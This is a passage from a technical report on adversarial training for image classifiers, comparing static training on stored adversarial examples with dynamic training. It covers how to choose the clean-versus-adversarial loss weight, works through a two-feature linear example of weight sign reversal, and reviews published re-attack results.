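Engstrom and colleagues also criticise the objective. Mądry and colleagues' training problem contains no clean term, and its attacker maximises the loss on the true label, whereas Kannan and colleagues include clean images and train on targeted attacks. The criticism of the clean term applies to any α below 1. By construction, minimising a mixed loss is not the same as minimising the worst-case loss, but the experiment does not show that the clean term caused the failure, because no run removed that term while keeping everything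 else the same.

With stored examples, the pairing term trains the network to give the same logits at xᵢ and at xᵢ + δᵢ for only one fixed δᵢ per example. A network can do this perfectly and still change its logits sharply in every other direction within the budget.

TRADES, a method from 2019, also compares the two versions of an image, but it drops the label from the adversarial term:

L_clean + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

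Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when two lists are equal and grows as they become more different. If the clean version of an image gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, and the adversarial version gets 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. If the network gives both versions the same wrong probabilities, the divergence is zero, although L_adv would be large, so only the clean term can correct the error.

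There is no exact conversion from β to α, but when the network is nearly certain of the right label on the clean image, the divergence approaches the ordinary adversarial loss. For those images, β = 1 acts like α = 0.5, and the common choice of β = 6 acts like α = 6/7, or about 0.86.

The notation for the coefficient also varies between papers. *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) writes it as 1/λ, while *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) writes it as λ. With λ = 6, the coefficient is 1/6 in the first notation and 6 in the second, so confusing the two changes it by a factor of 36.

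On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Hou and colleagues report 86.6% clean accuracy and 44.3% PGD accuracy with a TRADES coefficient of 1, and 81.2% and 53.5% with a coefficient of 6. On MNIST the same change left clean accuracy at 99.3% and raised PGD accuracy from 94.1% to 96.0%. With much smaller coefficients, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 91.4% at 0.05 and 92.6% at 0.01, still below the 93.7% of ordinary training. All of these figures come from dynamic training, because TRADES searches for the worst δ against the current network. A static version could reuse stored perturbations, but those would be the ones that most raised the source model's cross-entropy, not the ones that most separate the new network's predictions on the clean and perturbed inputs.

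### A different weight for each example

A single α counts every adversarial example equally, including those that the network already handles well. MART, a method from 2020, keeps the labelled adversarial loss and adds a divergence term with its own weight for each example:

L_adv + (1 − w) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where w comes from the network's confidence in the true class. Examples on which the network is unsure therefore count more. MART implementations also have an overall coefficient, and comparisons in Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, suggest that it matters much less than the coefficient in TRADES. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 5 to 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% and lowered PGD accuracy at 8/255 from 44.9% to 42.3%. Lowering the TRADES coefficient from 2 to 0.2 raised clean accuracy from 81.9% to 91.5% but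 took PGD accuracy from 41.5% to 3.3%. This is what the formulas would predict, since MART still trains on labelled adversarial examples when its coefficient is small, while TRADES is left with almost nothing but clean ones.

Lee and Chung weight each adversarial example by the entropy of a teacher network's output, which is high when the teacher spreads probability over several classes. They use adversarial distillation, which trains a small student network to match the outputs of a large robust teacher on adversarial examples made against the student. They found that some very robust teachers produced weak students. These teachers gave nearly all the probability to one class on most of the student's adversarial examples, and the students overfitted. With one such teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with their method, compared with 44.9% with the best earlier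 distillation method.

Their second version adds a clean term, weighted most heavily for examples with low adversarial weights. This resembles lowering α, but only where the student could learn little from the adversarial example. Across two teachers and two student networks on CIFAR-10, the clean term raised clean accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Earlier distillation methods had included a uniform clean term but set its coefficient to zero, because the loss in robustness outweighed the benefit.

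They also tested the extreme case, in which most weights are zero. Using only the 4,839 training examples whose perturbations affected the teacher much as they affected the student gave 44.0% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 44.4% for all 50,000. Clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.7%. Evidently, a small part of the adversarial data was enough to achieve most of the robustness, but the rest was needed to maintain clean accuracy.

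All of these attacks took place during training. A developer with a fixed set could imitate the method by computing each stored example's loss on the current network and raising the weights of those the network still misclassifies. Cross-entropy already does some of this reweighting (compare the 0.98 and 0.05 above). Late in fine-tuning, the stored examples with the highest loss may also be mostly mislabelled or ambiguous images, and giving them extra weight would encourage the network to memorise them.

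### Setting the weight during training

Instead of guessing α, a developer can decide how much clean loss is acceptable. Hou and colleagues state the problem for a network with ordinary training as

minimise L_adv, subject to L_clean ≤ L_clean(θ₀)

where θ₀ are the parameters before adversarial fine-tuning. The standard technique for such a constraint replaces it with a multiplier λ, which gives L_adv + λ · (L_clean − L_clean(θ₀)). Apart from scale and a constant, this is the weighted loss with α = 1/(1 + λ). An algorithm could raise λ whenever the clean loss is above its starting value and lower it otherwise, so that α adjusts itself. The clean loss should come from validation images, because a network that has memorised its training images starts with a training loss near zero, which leaves no room for any change.

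Hou and colleagues do not adjust λ in this way. They use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images to keep the network from forgetting its earlier training, and on CIFAR-10 they train on clean images alone for the last ten of 60 epochs. Averaged over the run, α is about 0.42. Their attack algorithm takes the clean-trained network as input, but the paper does not make clear whether they keep attacking that network or attack the one being fine-tuned as it changes. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 went from 93.7% to 93.8%. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 45.0% to 64.9% with a budget of 2/255, but only from 5.6% to 10.9% with a budget of 8/255.

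The clean result is encouraging for anyone fine-tuning on a fixed set, but the robustness figures are probably too high. The test attack took 20 steps of ε/20, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 44.1% accuracy at 2/255 in this test, while one in Hou and Liu's test, also 20-step PGD, kept 8.9%.

A fixed weight can also fail because the clean and adversarial gradients conflict. For example, if a network has two parameters, a clean gradient of (1, 0) and an adversarial gradient of (−2, 3), the combined gradient at α = 0.5 is (−0.5, 1.5). A small step against it raises the clean loss. For these gradients, only an α below 1/3 would lower the clean loss. Another remedy is to remove the part of the adversarial gradient that opposes the clean one, which leaves (0, 3). The combined gradient at α = 0.5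 is then (0.5, 1.5), and a small step against it lowers both losses. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) addresses this kind of conflict. The calculation applies to the clean loss only on the current batch and, with a fixed set, to the adversarial loss only on the stored examples.

### The trade-off as an input

A sweep over α produces a separate network for each value. A conditional network instead takes the desired setting as a second input, so the operator can change it after training. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the loss weight as this input. Hou and Liu use the perturbation budget ε. Their small auxiliary network converts ε into a scale and an offset for each channel of the main network's activations, adding 4.6% to the parameters of a ResNet-18.

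Hou and Liu left each training example clean with probability M/(M + 4) and otherwise perturbed it by attacking the current network with a budget of 1, 2, 4 or 8/255, each equally likely. On average, 4/(M + 4) of the examples were therefore adversarial. They varied M from 1 to 4. Each pair of numbers below is clean accuracy followed by PGD accuracy at 8/255.

| M | α | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 |
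|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 92.1% / 43.5% | 94.2% / 48.3% | 64.5% / 18.0% | 73.3% / 21.8% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 92.8% / 44.9% | 94.6% / 46.6% | 66.2% / 17.6% | 74.9% / 21.5% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 93.9% / 45.2% | 94.4% / 45.4% | 68.0% / 18.2% | 75.4% / 22.2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 93.6% / 44.2% | 94.9% / 43.7% | 68.7% / 18.0% | 76.5% / 21.1% |

Lowering α from 0.80 to 0.50 raised clean accuracy in all four cases, by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes). Robustness fell clearly only for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, by 4.6 points. In the other three cases it changed by less than a point between these two weights, which may be noise. The best weight also depended on the network. Hou and Liu's main results for CIFAR-10 match the rows for M = 3 with the ResNet-18 and M = 2 with the WideResNet.

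These accuracies hold only if the operator gives the network the attacker's correct budget. The ResNet-18's accuracy against an 8/255 attack fell from 45.2% to 11.7% when it was given a budget of 0, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 93.9% to 87.4% when it was given a budget of 8/255. The sweep therefore shows how to divide training between two modes of one network. An ordinary network has to handle both kinds of image in one mode, so its trade-off may be steeper.

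Raising the training budget ε also trades clean accuracy for robustness. Hou and Liu trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with α = 1 and different budgets. A training budget of 1/255 gave 93.1% clean accuracy and 20.5% under PGD at 8/255, while a training budget of 8/255 gave 84.1% and 43.1%. A developer who wants to recover clean accuracy should therefore try a smaller ε as well as a smaller α, although with a fixed set each new ε requires attacking the source model again.

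### The validation measure decides the answer

The usual way to choose α is to fine-tune the same source model with several values, score each resulting model on validation data, and keep the value that scores best. With static training, the fine-tuning takes little compute because every run can use the same stored adversarial examples, but scoring the models is difficult.

The sweep by Kurakin and colleagues shows how much depends on it. Under the single-step attack, any number of adversarial images was far better than none. But they also tested a network trained at their main setting of α ≈ 0.23 with a basic iterative attack, which repeats small FGSM steps. At a budget of 16 it classified 23.2% of the images correctly, compared with 25.9% for ordinary training. It was also behind at budgets of 2, 4 and 8, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Judged by the iterative attack, α = 0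 was better than α = 0.23. (Another iterative attack, aimed at the least likely class, put the adversarially trained network slightly ahead.)

A weak test attack can even make a defective model look robust. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM, accuracy under attack at a budget of 8 was 88.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 76.6%. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and they believe the network had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation, an effect they call label leaking. It disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label. Stored FGSM examples could leak labels in the same way, perhaps more easily, because the source model that shapes the perturbations never changes. Fixed-set accuracy above clean accuracy is a warning sign of label leaking. One precaution is to compute the stored perturbations from the source model's predicted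 label but still train with the true label.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that resist FGSM but not PGD after single-step dynamic training, like the one that Mądry and colleagues trained. One of these networks had high FGSM accuracy at ε = 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255, even though the smaller change should be easier to resist. Kurakin and colleagues had also found that training at one fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they drew ε at random for each image. A fixed set made at a single ε carries the same risk, so the validation attacks should include smaller values too.

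Fixed-set accuracy and re-attack accuracy can favour different weights, even without leakage. A higher α trains the network more heavily on the source model's perturbations. Fixed-set accuracy tends to rise as a result, because the validation examples contain the same kind of perturbation, but re-attack accuracy may not. In Thakur and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with stored examples, a larger adversarial share hardly changed how often FGSM fooled the retrained network. The experiment did not vary the weight alone, but it gives no evidence that a higher weight improves robustness to a new attack.

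Suppose, for illustration, that a sweep gives these results:

| α | Clean accuracy | Fixed-set accuracy | Re-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 70% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 88% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 94% | 12% |

The average of clean and fixed-set accuracy is highest at α = 0.9 (91%, against 90% at 0.5). The average of clean and re-attack accuracy is highest at 0.5 (52%, against 50% at 0.9). A developer who chose α by the first score would give up 4 points of clean accuracy for better resistance to perturbations that a white-box attacker has no reason to reuse. The first score is right only if the expected attacks come from the source model or a similar one, for instance when the source model is public and the fine-tuned one is not.

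Averaging also replaces one arbitrary weight with another. It is simpler to set a minimum clean accuracy and, among the values of α that meet it, choose the one with the highest re-attack accuracy, with α = 0 included as a baseline. The re-attack should be PGD with enough steps that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. On 500 validation images, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a sweep of that size cannot distinguish neighbouring values of α whose accuracies differ by a point or two. If re-attack accuracy varies by no more than that error, the smaller α is the better choice.

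## A worked example of a fixed set and its weight

For a linear classifier with two input features, every step of static adversarial training, including the effect of the adversarial weight α, can be solved exactly. The calculation is this report's own illustration, not a published experiment.

### Two features, one of them fragile

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the two features are independent and normally distributed. Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1, and feature 2 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1. The attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 0.5.

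Feature 2 predicts the label better on clean data, because its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, compared with one for feature 1. But it is fragile, because the budget is larger than its mean and an attacker can therefore move a typical positive example to where the negative ones usually lie. The same attack on feature 1 only halves feature 1's mean.

The classifier answers with the sign of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Fitting it by least squares, instead of the usual cross-entropy, gives a simple formula for the weights:

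w ∝ Σ⁻¹m

Here m is the mean of the positive class and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Only the ratio of the weights affects the answers, so the constant of proportionality does not matter. The accuracy is Φ(mean score of the positive class / standard deviation of the score), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The source model trains on clean data, so its weights are proportional to 1/1² and 0.3/0.1², or 1 and 30. The score of a positive example has mean 1 + 30 × 0.3 = 10 and variance 1 + 900 × 0.01 = 10, so clean accuracy is Φ(10/√10), or 99.9%.

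The worst perturbation for a linear classifier is −yε · sign(w), which moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that makes the correct label score lower. Both source weights are positive, so the attacker subtracts 0.5 from both features of every positive example and adds 0.5 to both features of every negative one. The mean score of the positives drops by 0.5 × 31 = 15.5, to −5.5, and accuracy falls to 4.1%. These perturbed points make up the fixed adversarial set. In this set, feature 1 has mean 0.5y and feature 2 has mean −0.2y, so feature 2 now has, on average, the opposite sign to the label.

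### Fitting the mixture

The developer now refits the classifier on the clean and stored points with an adversarial weight of α. The mean of the positive class in this mixture is

m = (1 − 0.5α, 0.3 − 0.5α)

The positive class also consists of two clusters, which lie 0.5 apart in both features. This adds v = 0.25α(1 − α) to both variances and to the covariance between the features. Solving for the weights gives

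w₁ ∝ 0.01(1 − 0.5α) + 0.7v

w₂ ∝ 0.3 − 0.5α − 0.7v

For example, α = 0.2 gives v = 0.04 and weights proportional to 0.037 and 0.172, a ratio of 4.65. Re-attack accuracy is the accuracy after the attacker recomputes −yε · sign(w) with the new weights.

| α | w₂/w₁ | Clean accuracy | Fixed-set accuracy | Re-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 99.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.65 | 98.5% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
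| 0.4 | 1.16 | 91.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 85.0% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 0.6 | −0.86 | 77.0% | 74.8% | 42.7% |
| 0.8 | −3.76 | 45.2% | 88.0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | −40 | 0.4% | 98.0% | 0.0% |

Up to α = 0.5, both weights are positive, so the worst perturbation is the stored one. Fixed-set accuracy and re-attack accuracy are therefore equal, and both rise as the classifier relies less on feature 2. Near α = 0.51, the weight on feature 2 becomes negative, and the classifier starts to treat a low value of feature 2 as evidence for the positive class. That relationship holds in the stored adversarial examples but not in the clean ones. Fixed-set accuracy keeps rising, but a new attack can exploit the negative weight by raising feature 2 where the stored attack lowered it.

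At α = 0.6, the classifier already gives feature 2 a negative weight, even though the feature's mean in the mixture is exactly zero. The weight is negative because the stored perturbation moves both features together. Subtracting some of feature 2 from feature 1 cancels part of that shared shift, so the score varies less within each class. This works only as long as the attacker keeps moving the features in the same direction.

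The best linear classifier under attack uses only feature 1, with 84.1% clean accuracy and 69.1% under attack. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that the optimal linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack moves each class mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Here, this leaves feature 1 with a mean of 0.5 and removes feature 2. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that no nonlinear classifier can do better on normally distributed classes like these, so no network can exceed 69.1% accuracy under this attack.

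Static training reaches this ceiling at α ≈ 0.513, where w₂ = 0. Re-attack accuracy falls much more when α is slightly too high than when it is slightly too low. It is 68.3% at α = 0.5 but only 42.7% at α = 0.6. As in the sweep at the end of the previous section, choosing the weight by fixed-set accuracy gives too high a value, here α = 1.

Stopping early can have a similar effect to choosing the right loss weight. If the developer fine-tunes from the source model with α = 1 and small gradient steps, the weight on feature 2 goes from about 2.7 to −3.8. When it crosses zero, the weight on feature 1 is about 0.4, so the classifier uses feature 1 alone. But the developer can't tell from the fixed set that this is the time to stop, because accuracy on it is still rising.

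### Why several fragile features have no single good weight

The same calculation works for any number of independent features, provided that the source model gives them all positive weights. Feature j, with mean μⱼy and standard deviation σⱼ, gets the weight

wⱼ ∝ (μⱼ − t) / σⱼ²

where

t = (αε + vA) / (1 + vB), with v = ε²α(1 − α), A = the sum of μⱼ/σⱼ², and B = the sum of 1/σⱼ²

The threshold t is the same for every feature. Features with means above t keep their positive weights, and those with means below t get negative weights. At α = 1, t equals ε, so static training subtracts the same amount from each mean as the optimal robust classifier does. Unlike that classifier, static training doesn't stop at zero, so every fragile feature gets a negative weight.

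A smaller α can remove one fragile feature from the classifier by putting t on that feature's mean, but it cannot remove two fragile features with different means at once. Suppose the data also has a feature 3, with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.1. Its weight crosses zero at α ≈ 0.018, while the weight on feature 2 now crosses zero only at α ≈ 0.96. Between these values, the classifier uses feature 2 in its original direction and feature 3 in reverse.

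At α = 0.5, this classifier gets 93.8% of clean points and 96.0% of the stored adversarial points right, but its re-attack accuracy is below 0.1%. It relies mainly on the difference between features 2 and 3, which the stored perturbation leaves unchanged because it moves both by the same amount. A new attack changes that difference by moving the two features in opposite directions. The best re-attack accuracy at any α is about 5%, although a classifier using only feature 1 would get 69.1%.

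An image classifier uses many fragile features of different strengths, so the two-feature case probably overstates how well static training works. A sweep over α can still find the best compromise, but even that may be poor.

### Adversarial training as a game

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this reversal does not depend on normal distributions or least squares. They treat training as a game in which the attacker picks a perturbation for each example to raise the classifier's loss and the trainer picks weights to lower it. They train a linear classifier to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), plus a penalty on large weights. Each feature has mean μᵢy and is independent of the others given the label, but its distribution can otherwise have any shape.

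They call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, meaning that the attacker can move its mean to or past zero. Feature 2 in the example above is non-robust, and feature 1 is robust.

The paper's first theorem covers the case where the two players take turns and each makes the best possible reply to the other's last move. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is zero or negative, and vice versa.

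If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the worst perturbation subtracts ε from the feature on every positive example and adds ε on every negative one. The mean for the positive class becomes μᵢ − ε, which is at most zero, so on average the perturbed feature indicates the wrong class or neither class. Balcan and colleagues then prove that a positive weight on such a feature cannot be optimal. Because the feature is independent of the others, setting its weight to zero does not increase the average hinge loss, and it lowers the penalty on large weights.

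Static adversarial training with α = 1 is one round of this game. The trainer produces the source model, the attacker responds with the stored examples, and the trainer fine-tunes on them to convergence. The theorem predicts the bottom row of the table, where the weight on feature 2 has changed sign. It does not cover smaller values of α, because the trainer in this game uses no clean examples. Enough clean data prevents the reversal in the two-feature case, but with three features a clean share of one half was not enough.

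Sign reversal may also explain some measured failures. For example, Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression on a fixed set made from census data, and it collapsed when attacked again.

More rounds of adversarial training may not help. With α = 1 and only the latest adversarial set, the ratio of the weights in the two-feature example goes from 30 to −40 after the first round. The next attacker subtracts 0.5 from feature 1 and adds 0.5 to feature 2 on the positive examples, giving them means of 0.5 and 0.8. Refitting then produces a ratio of 160. The following attack is the same as the original one, so the ratio returns to −40 and continues to alternate between −40 and 160 forever. Clean accuracy switches between 0.4% and 99.9%, and re-attack accuracy never exceeds 2.5%. A developer who planned to retrain until the attack found no new examples would never finish if each round discarded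 the previous set.

Balcan and colleagues prove that alternating best replies can fail to converge in much more general cases. When a non-robust weight changes sign or drops to zero, it moves by at least its own size, so the classifier can converge only if its non-robust weights shrink towards zero. Balcan and colleagues show that these weights stay large if the data has enough non-robust features, the budget is more than twice the mean of each of these features, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

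They also tested this on artificial data with one feature that matched the label y 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features, each with mean 0.01y. With a budget of 0.02, alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack.

### The equilibrium, and a fixed set that would work

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Balcan and colleagues prove that this game has one, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature.

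At the constructed equilibrium, the attacker changes robust features by the full ε but shifts each non-robust feature only enough to make its mean zero in both classes. The trainer then gains nothing by using that feature, and once its weight is zero, no other change to it would raise the loss.

In the two-feature example, the equilibrium attack on a positive example subtracts 0.5 from feature 1 and 0.3 from feature 2. If the developer stored the perturbed examples and trained on them with α = 1, the class mean would be (0.5, 0) and the classifier would use only feature 1. A fixed set can therefore teach robustness, at least to a linear classifier. The usual procedure does not produce this set, because an attack on the source model subtracts 0.5 from feature 2 instead of 0.3. To build the right set, the developer would have to know which features are non-robust and what their means are, which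 nobody can list for a photograph.

Training can reach the equilibrium classifier without storing any adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation reduces the score of a positive example by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Balcan and colleagues put this formula into the loss and minimise the result. On average, each unit of weight on feature 2 would then raise the correct label's score by 0.3, but the attack would lower it by 0.5, so the best weight is zero. On their artificial data, this method scored 70% on both clean and attacked examples, as expected when the only robust feature is right 70% of the time.

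### Why small steps help

Dynamic adversarial training also alternates between attacker and trainer, but the trainer usually takes only one gradient step before the next attack. The non-convergence theorem assumes that the trainer finds the best weights for each set of adversarial examples, so it does not directly apply to this procedure.

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, works out what happens to a single weight under a simple loss equal to minus the score for the correct label. With a learning rate η, the average update is

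wⱼ ← wⱼ + η(μⱼ − ε · sign(wⱼ))

With η = 0.01, the weight on feature 2 falls by 0.002 per step when it is positive and rises by 0.008 per step when it is negative. It starts at zero and stays between −0.002 and 0.01. The weight on feature 1 grows by 0.005 per step and reaches about 5 after 1,000 steps, so the influence of feature 2 becomes negligible. The sign of feature 2's weight still reverses, but each reversal changes the weight by only a single step, whereas full refitting moves it all the way to the opposite weight.

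Balcan and colleagues varied the number of training steps per attack for a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 64/255. With one step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as minimising the worst-case loss directly. Adding one step lowered its accuracy under attack by about 10 points, and adding two lowered it by almost 20. This is the best evidence that the number of training steps per attack matters, though it comes from an easy task and a linear model.

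Full refitting is not safe even if the trainer keeps all the old adversarial examples. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate with a margin, and measures the attacker's change by its Euclidean length. If the trainer finds some classifier that fits every clean and adversarial example so far, the number of rounds needed to move the boundary far enough from the data can be exponential in the number of features. If the trainer instead takes gradient steps on the current adversarial examples, the number is polynomial in the relevant quantities.

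The exponential bound is for the worst case, in which the trainer keeps choosing the least robust classifier that fits. But it shows that a perfect score on every stored example, even after many rounds, does not guarantee much robustness. Gradient steps do better because each one lowers the worst-case loss directly, by the argument from Danskin's theorem given earlier.

Small steps do not guarantee a lasting balance in deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes dynamic training as a game that stays balanced as long as the trainer cannot memorise the non-robust features in the training examples. When the learning rate drops late in training, the network starts to memorise them, which gives attackers a new way to fool it on test images.

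### What a nonlinear network can do

A linear classifier has to give feature 2 the same weight for every input, so learning the stored examples interferes with its classification of clean ones, but a nonlinear network can apply different rules in different regions of the input space.

In the two-feature example, the clean positives cluster around (1, 0.3) and the stored adversarial negatives around (−0.5, 0.2). A classifier can draw one straight boundary halfway between these clusters for x₂ > 0, and its mirror image for x₂ < 0:

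answer +1 when 1.5x₁ + 10x₂ > 2.875 · sign(x₂)

This rule classifies about 82% of clean points and 80% of stored adversarial points correctly, a better average than any linear classifier in the table achieves. But its re-attack accuracy is about 8%, compared with 68.3% for the linear classifier at α = 0.5. A new attacker can move most positive points to just above x₂ = 0, where the rule outputs +1 only if x₁ is very high. Training used the rule's extra flexibility to fit the gap between two particular clusters, and nothing in the stored data penalized this.

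Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, provide a neural-network version of the bottom row of the table. To find out whether a company could make its published images useless as training data, they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, stored the results with their correct labels, and trained new networks on them from scratch. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the stored images correctly but only 6.25% of clean test images, which is worse than guessing. Training on images with random noise instead gave 90.52% accuracy on clean test images, so distortion alone does not explain the failure.

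Their explanation closely resembles sign reversal. When an attack makes the source model classify a picture of a dog as a cat, it adds features that are useful for recognising cats. Training on this picture with the label "dog" teaches the new network to associate those features with dogs, so it misclassifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the source model's wrong predictions, clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

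The result was very different when 10% of the training images were clean and 90% were adversarial. The ResNet-18 then reached 85.34% clean accuracy, slightly above the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean images alone. At α = 0.9, the linear classifier in the two-feature example would classify only 14.5% of clean points correctly. The network probably learned to distinguish clean from adversarial images well enough to use the features differently in each, which a linear classifier cannot do. Fine-tuning from the source model should make this even easier to learn, since that model already classifies clean images well. High clean accuracy at a high α is therefore no evidence that a network has avoided learning the reversed features.

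A nonlinear boundary can also help. If one class forms a ring around the other, a circular boundary can separate them where no straight one could, and it can leave room for perturbations on both sides. However, learning a boundary with that much room usually requires training on attacks against the current network.

Linear examples can also understate the loss of clean accuracy. Hayes proves that a linear classifier can reach the best possible clean accuracy on normally distributed data however large the perturbation budget used in training, even when the attacks effectively swap the labels. In one test, a budget 20 times the feature's mean still gave 84.06% clean accuracy, against a maximum of 84.13%. Deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not show this property, and Hayes warns against applying results from such simple settings to them.

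## What the fine-tuned network resists and what still fools it

In experiments on images, a network fine-tuned on stored adversarial examples usually classifies unseen examples of the same kind almost as well as clean images. A new attack on the fine-tuned network usually still works, though it may need a larger change to the image.

### Accuracy before and after

Thakur and colleagues attacked a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet on TinyImageNet, then retrained each with one adversarial image added for every clean training image. They used DeepFool, FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches by numerical optimisation for a small change that produces a chosen wrong class. They measured the fooling ratios by attacking each model before retraining and again afterwards.

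| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Fixed-set accuracy after | Fooling ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 92.4%, 92.0% | 90.1% | 99%, 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 92.4%, 92.4% | 90.8% | 100%, 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 92.4%, 92.5% | 90.2% | 92.8%, 44.7% |
| TinyImageNet | DeepFool | 72.4%, 72.4% | 71% | 99%, 99% |
| TinyImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 72.4%, 72.1% | 70% | 99%, 99% |
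| TinyImageNet | FGSM | 72.4%, 72.3% | 69.2% | 98%, 48.1% |

The fixed-set figures come from test images, so the networks learned to handle the source model's perturbations on new images and did not just memorise the training examples. Their clean accuracy hardly fell.

The 99% fooling ratios are weaker evidence of failure than they look. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed limit on how much they can change an input, so they eventually find a change that alters the answer of almost any network, even a robust one. If retraining had doubled the size of the change needed, the fooling ratio would still have been 99%. Thakur and colleagues do not report how large the changes were.

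FGSM did worse on re-attack, which they attribute to its simplicity. FGSM is also the only one of the three attacks that cannot make a larger change to the input when the network becomes harder to fool. They did not try a stronger attack, such as PGD, with the same budget, so the 44.7% may overstate how much the network improved.

In the original DeepFool experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on a fixed set, and they measured how large a change DeepFool needed to fool them. After fine-tuning, the average change grew by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for a larger CIFAR-10 network. For the CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length to about 3.2%, which is still small. Static training can therefore provide some real robustness, even if DeepFool still fools the network nearly every time.

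Fine-tuning on FGSM images sometimes made the networks easier to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM changes were too large. To test this, they fine-tuned on DeepFool changes scaled up by factors of two and three, and robustness fell. Some of the enlarged changes actually turned a "1" into a "7", so the network was learning from wrong labels.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* also reported a modest improvement, against a re-attack with a fixed budget. The researchers stored ten perturbations and added one to each training image with probability 0.5. They kept the directions fixed during fine-tuning but scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the classifier on that image. They found that this scaling led to less overfitting than adding the same perturbation to every image. If they recomputed the scale as the network changed, which the paper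 leaves unclear, the training was partly dynamic.

The breast-tissue study, *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, used FGSM, PGD and a related iterative attack. Clean accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. The defended network had a 90% success rate on known adversarial examples, but the researchers found new ones "without much difficulty", though they give no figure. They retrained only the dense layers, so the result may understate what static training of a whole network can do.

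The same study tested two defences that use an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to remove the perturbation. They handled only 60.4% and 70.5% of the known examples. However, new attacks on them sometimes needed changes that people could see, and the researchers judged both defences more robust to new attacks than adversarial training. Adversarial training handled more of the known examples, so a developer who tested only on those would have chosen it over the other two.

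Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, put an autoencoder in front of an unchanged MNIST classifier and trained it to undo stored perturbations. With FGSM, the combined network correctly classified 88.5% of examples made against the original classifier, but only 13.8% of examples made against the combination. With Carlini–Wagner, the corresponding figures were 95.4% and 0.1%. The researchers explain the 95.4% by saying that the attack depends on the exact decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary defeats it.

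The study's stated FGSM budget of 0.03 allows a Euclidean distance of at most 0.84 on an MNIST image, but the reported average distances range from 4.6 to 15. It is therefore unclear whether the old and new attacks used perturbations of the same size.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that training only a filter can lower the white-box robustness of a classifier that has already had adversarial training, as some filters did. They suggest that one cause is the use of static examples, made against the classifier without the filter. Attacking the filter and classifier together during training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

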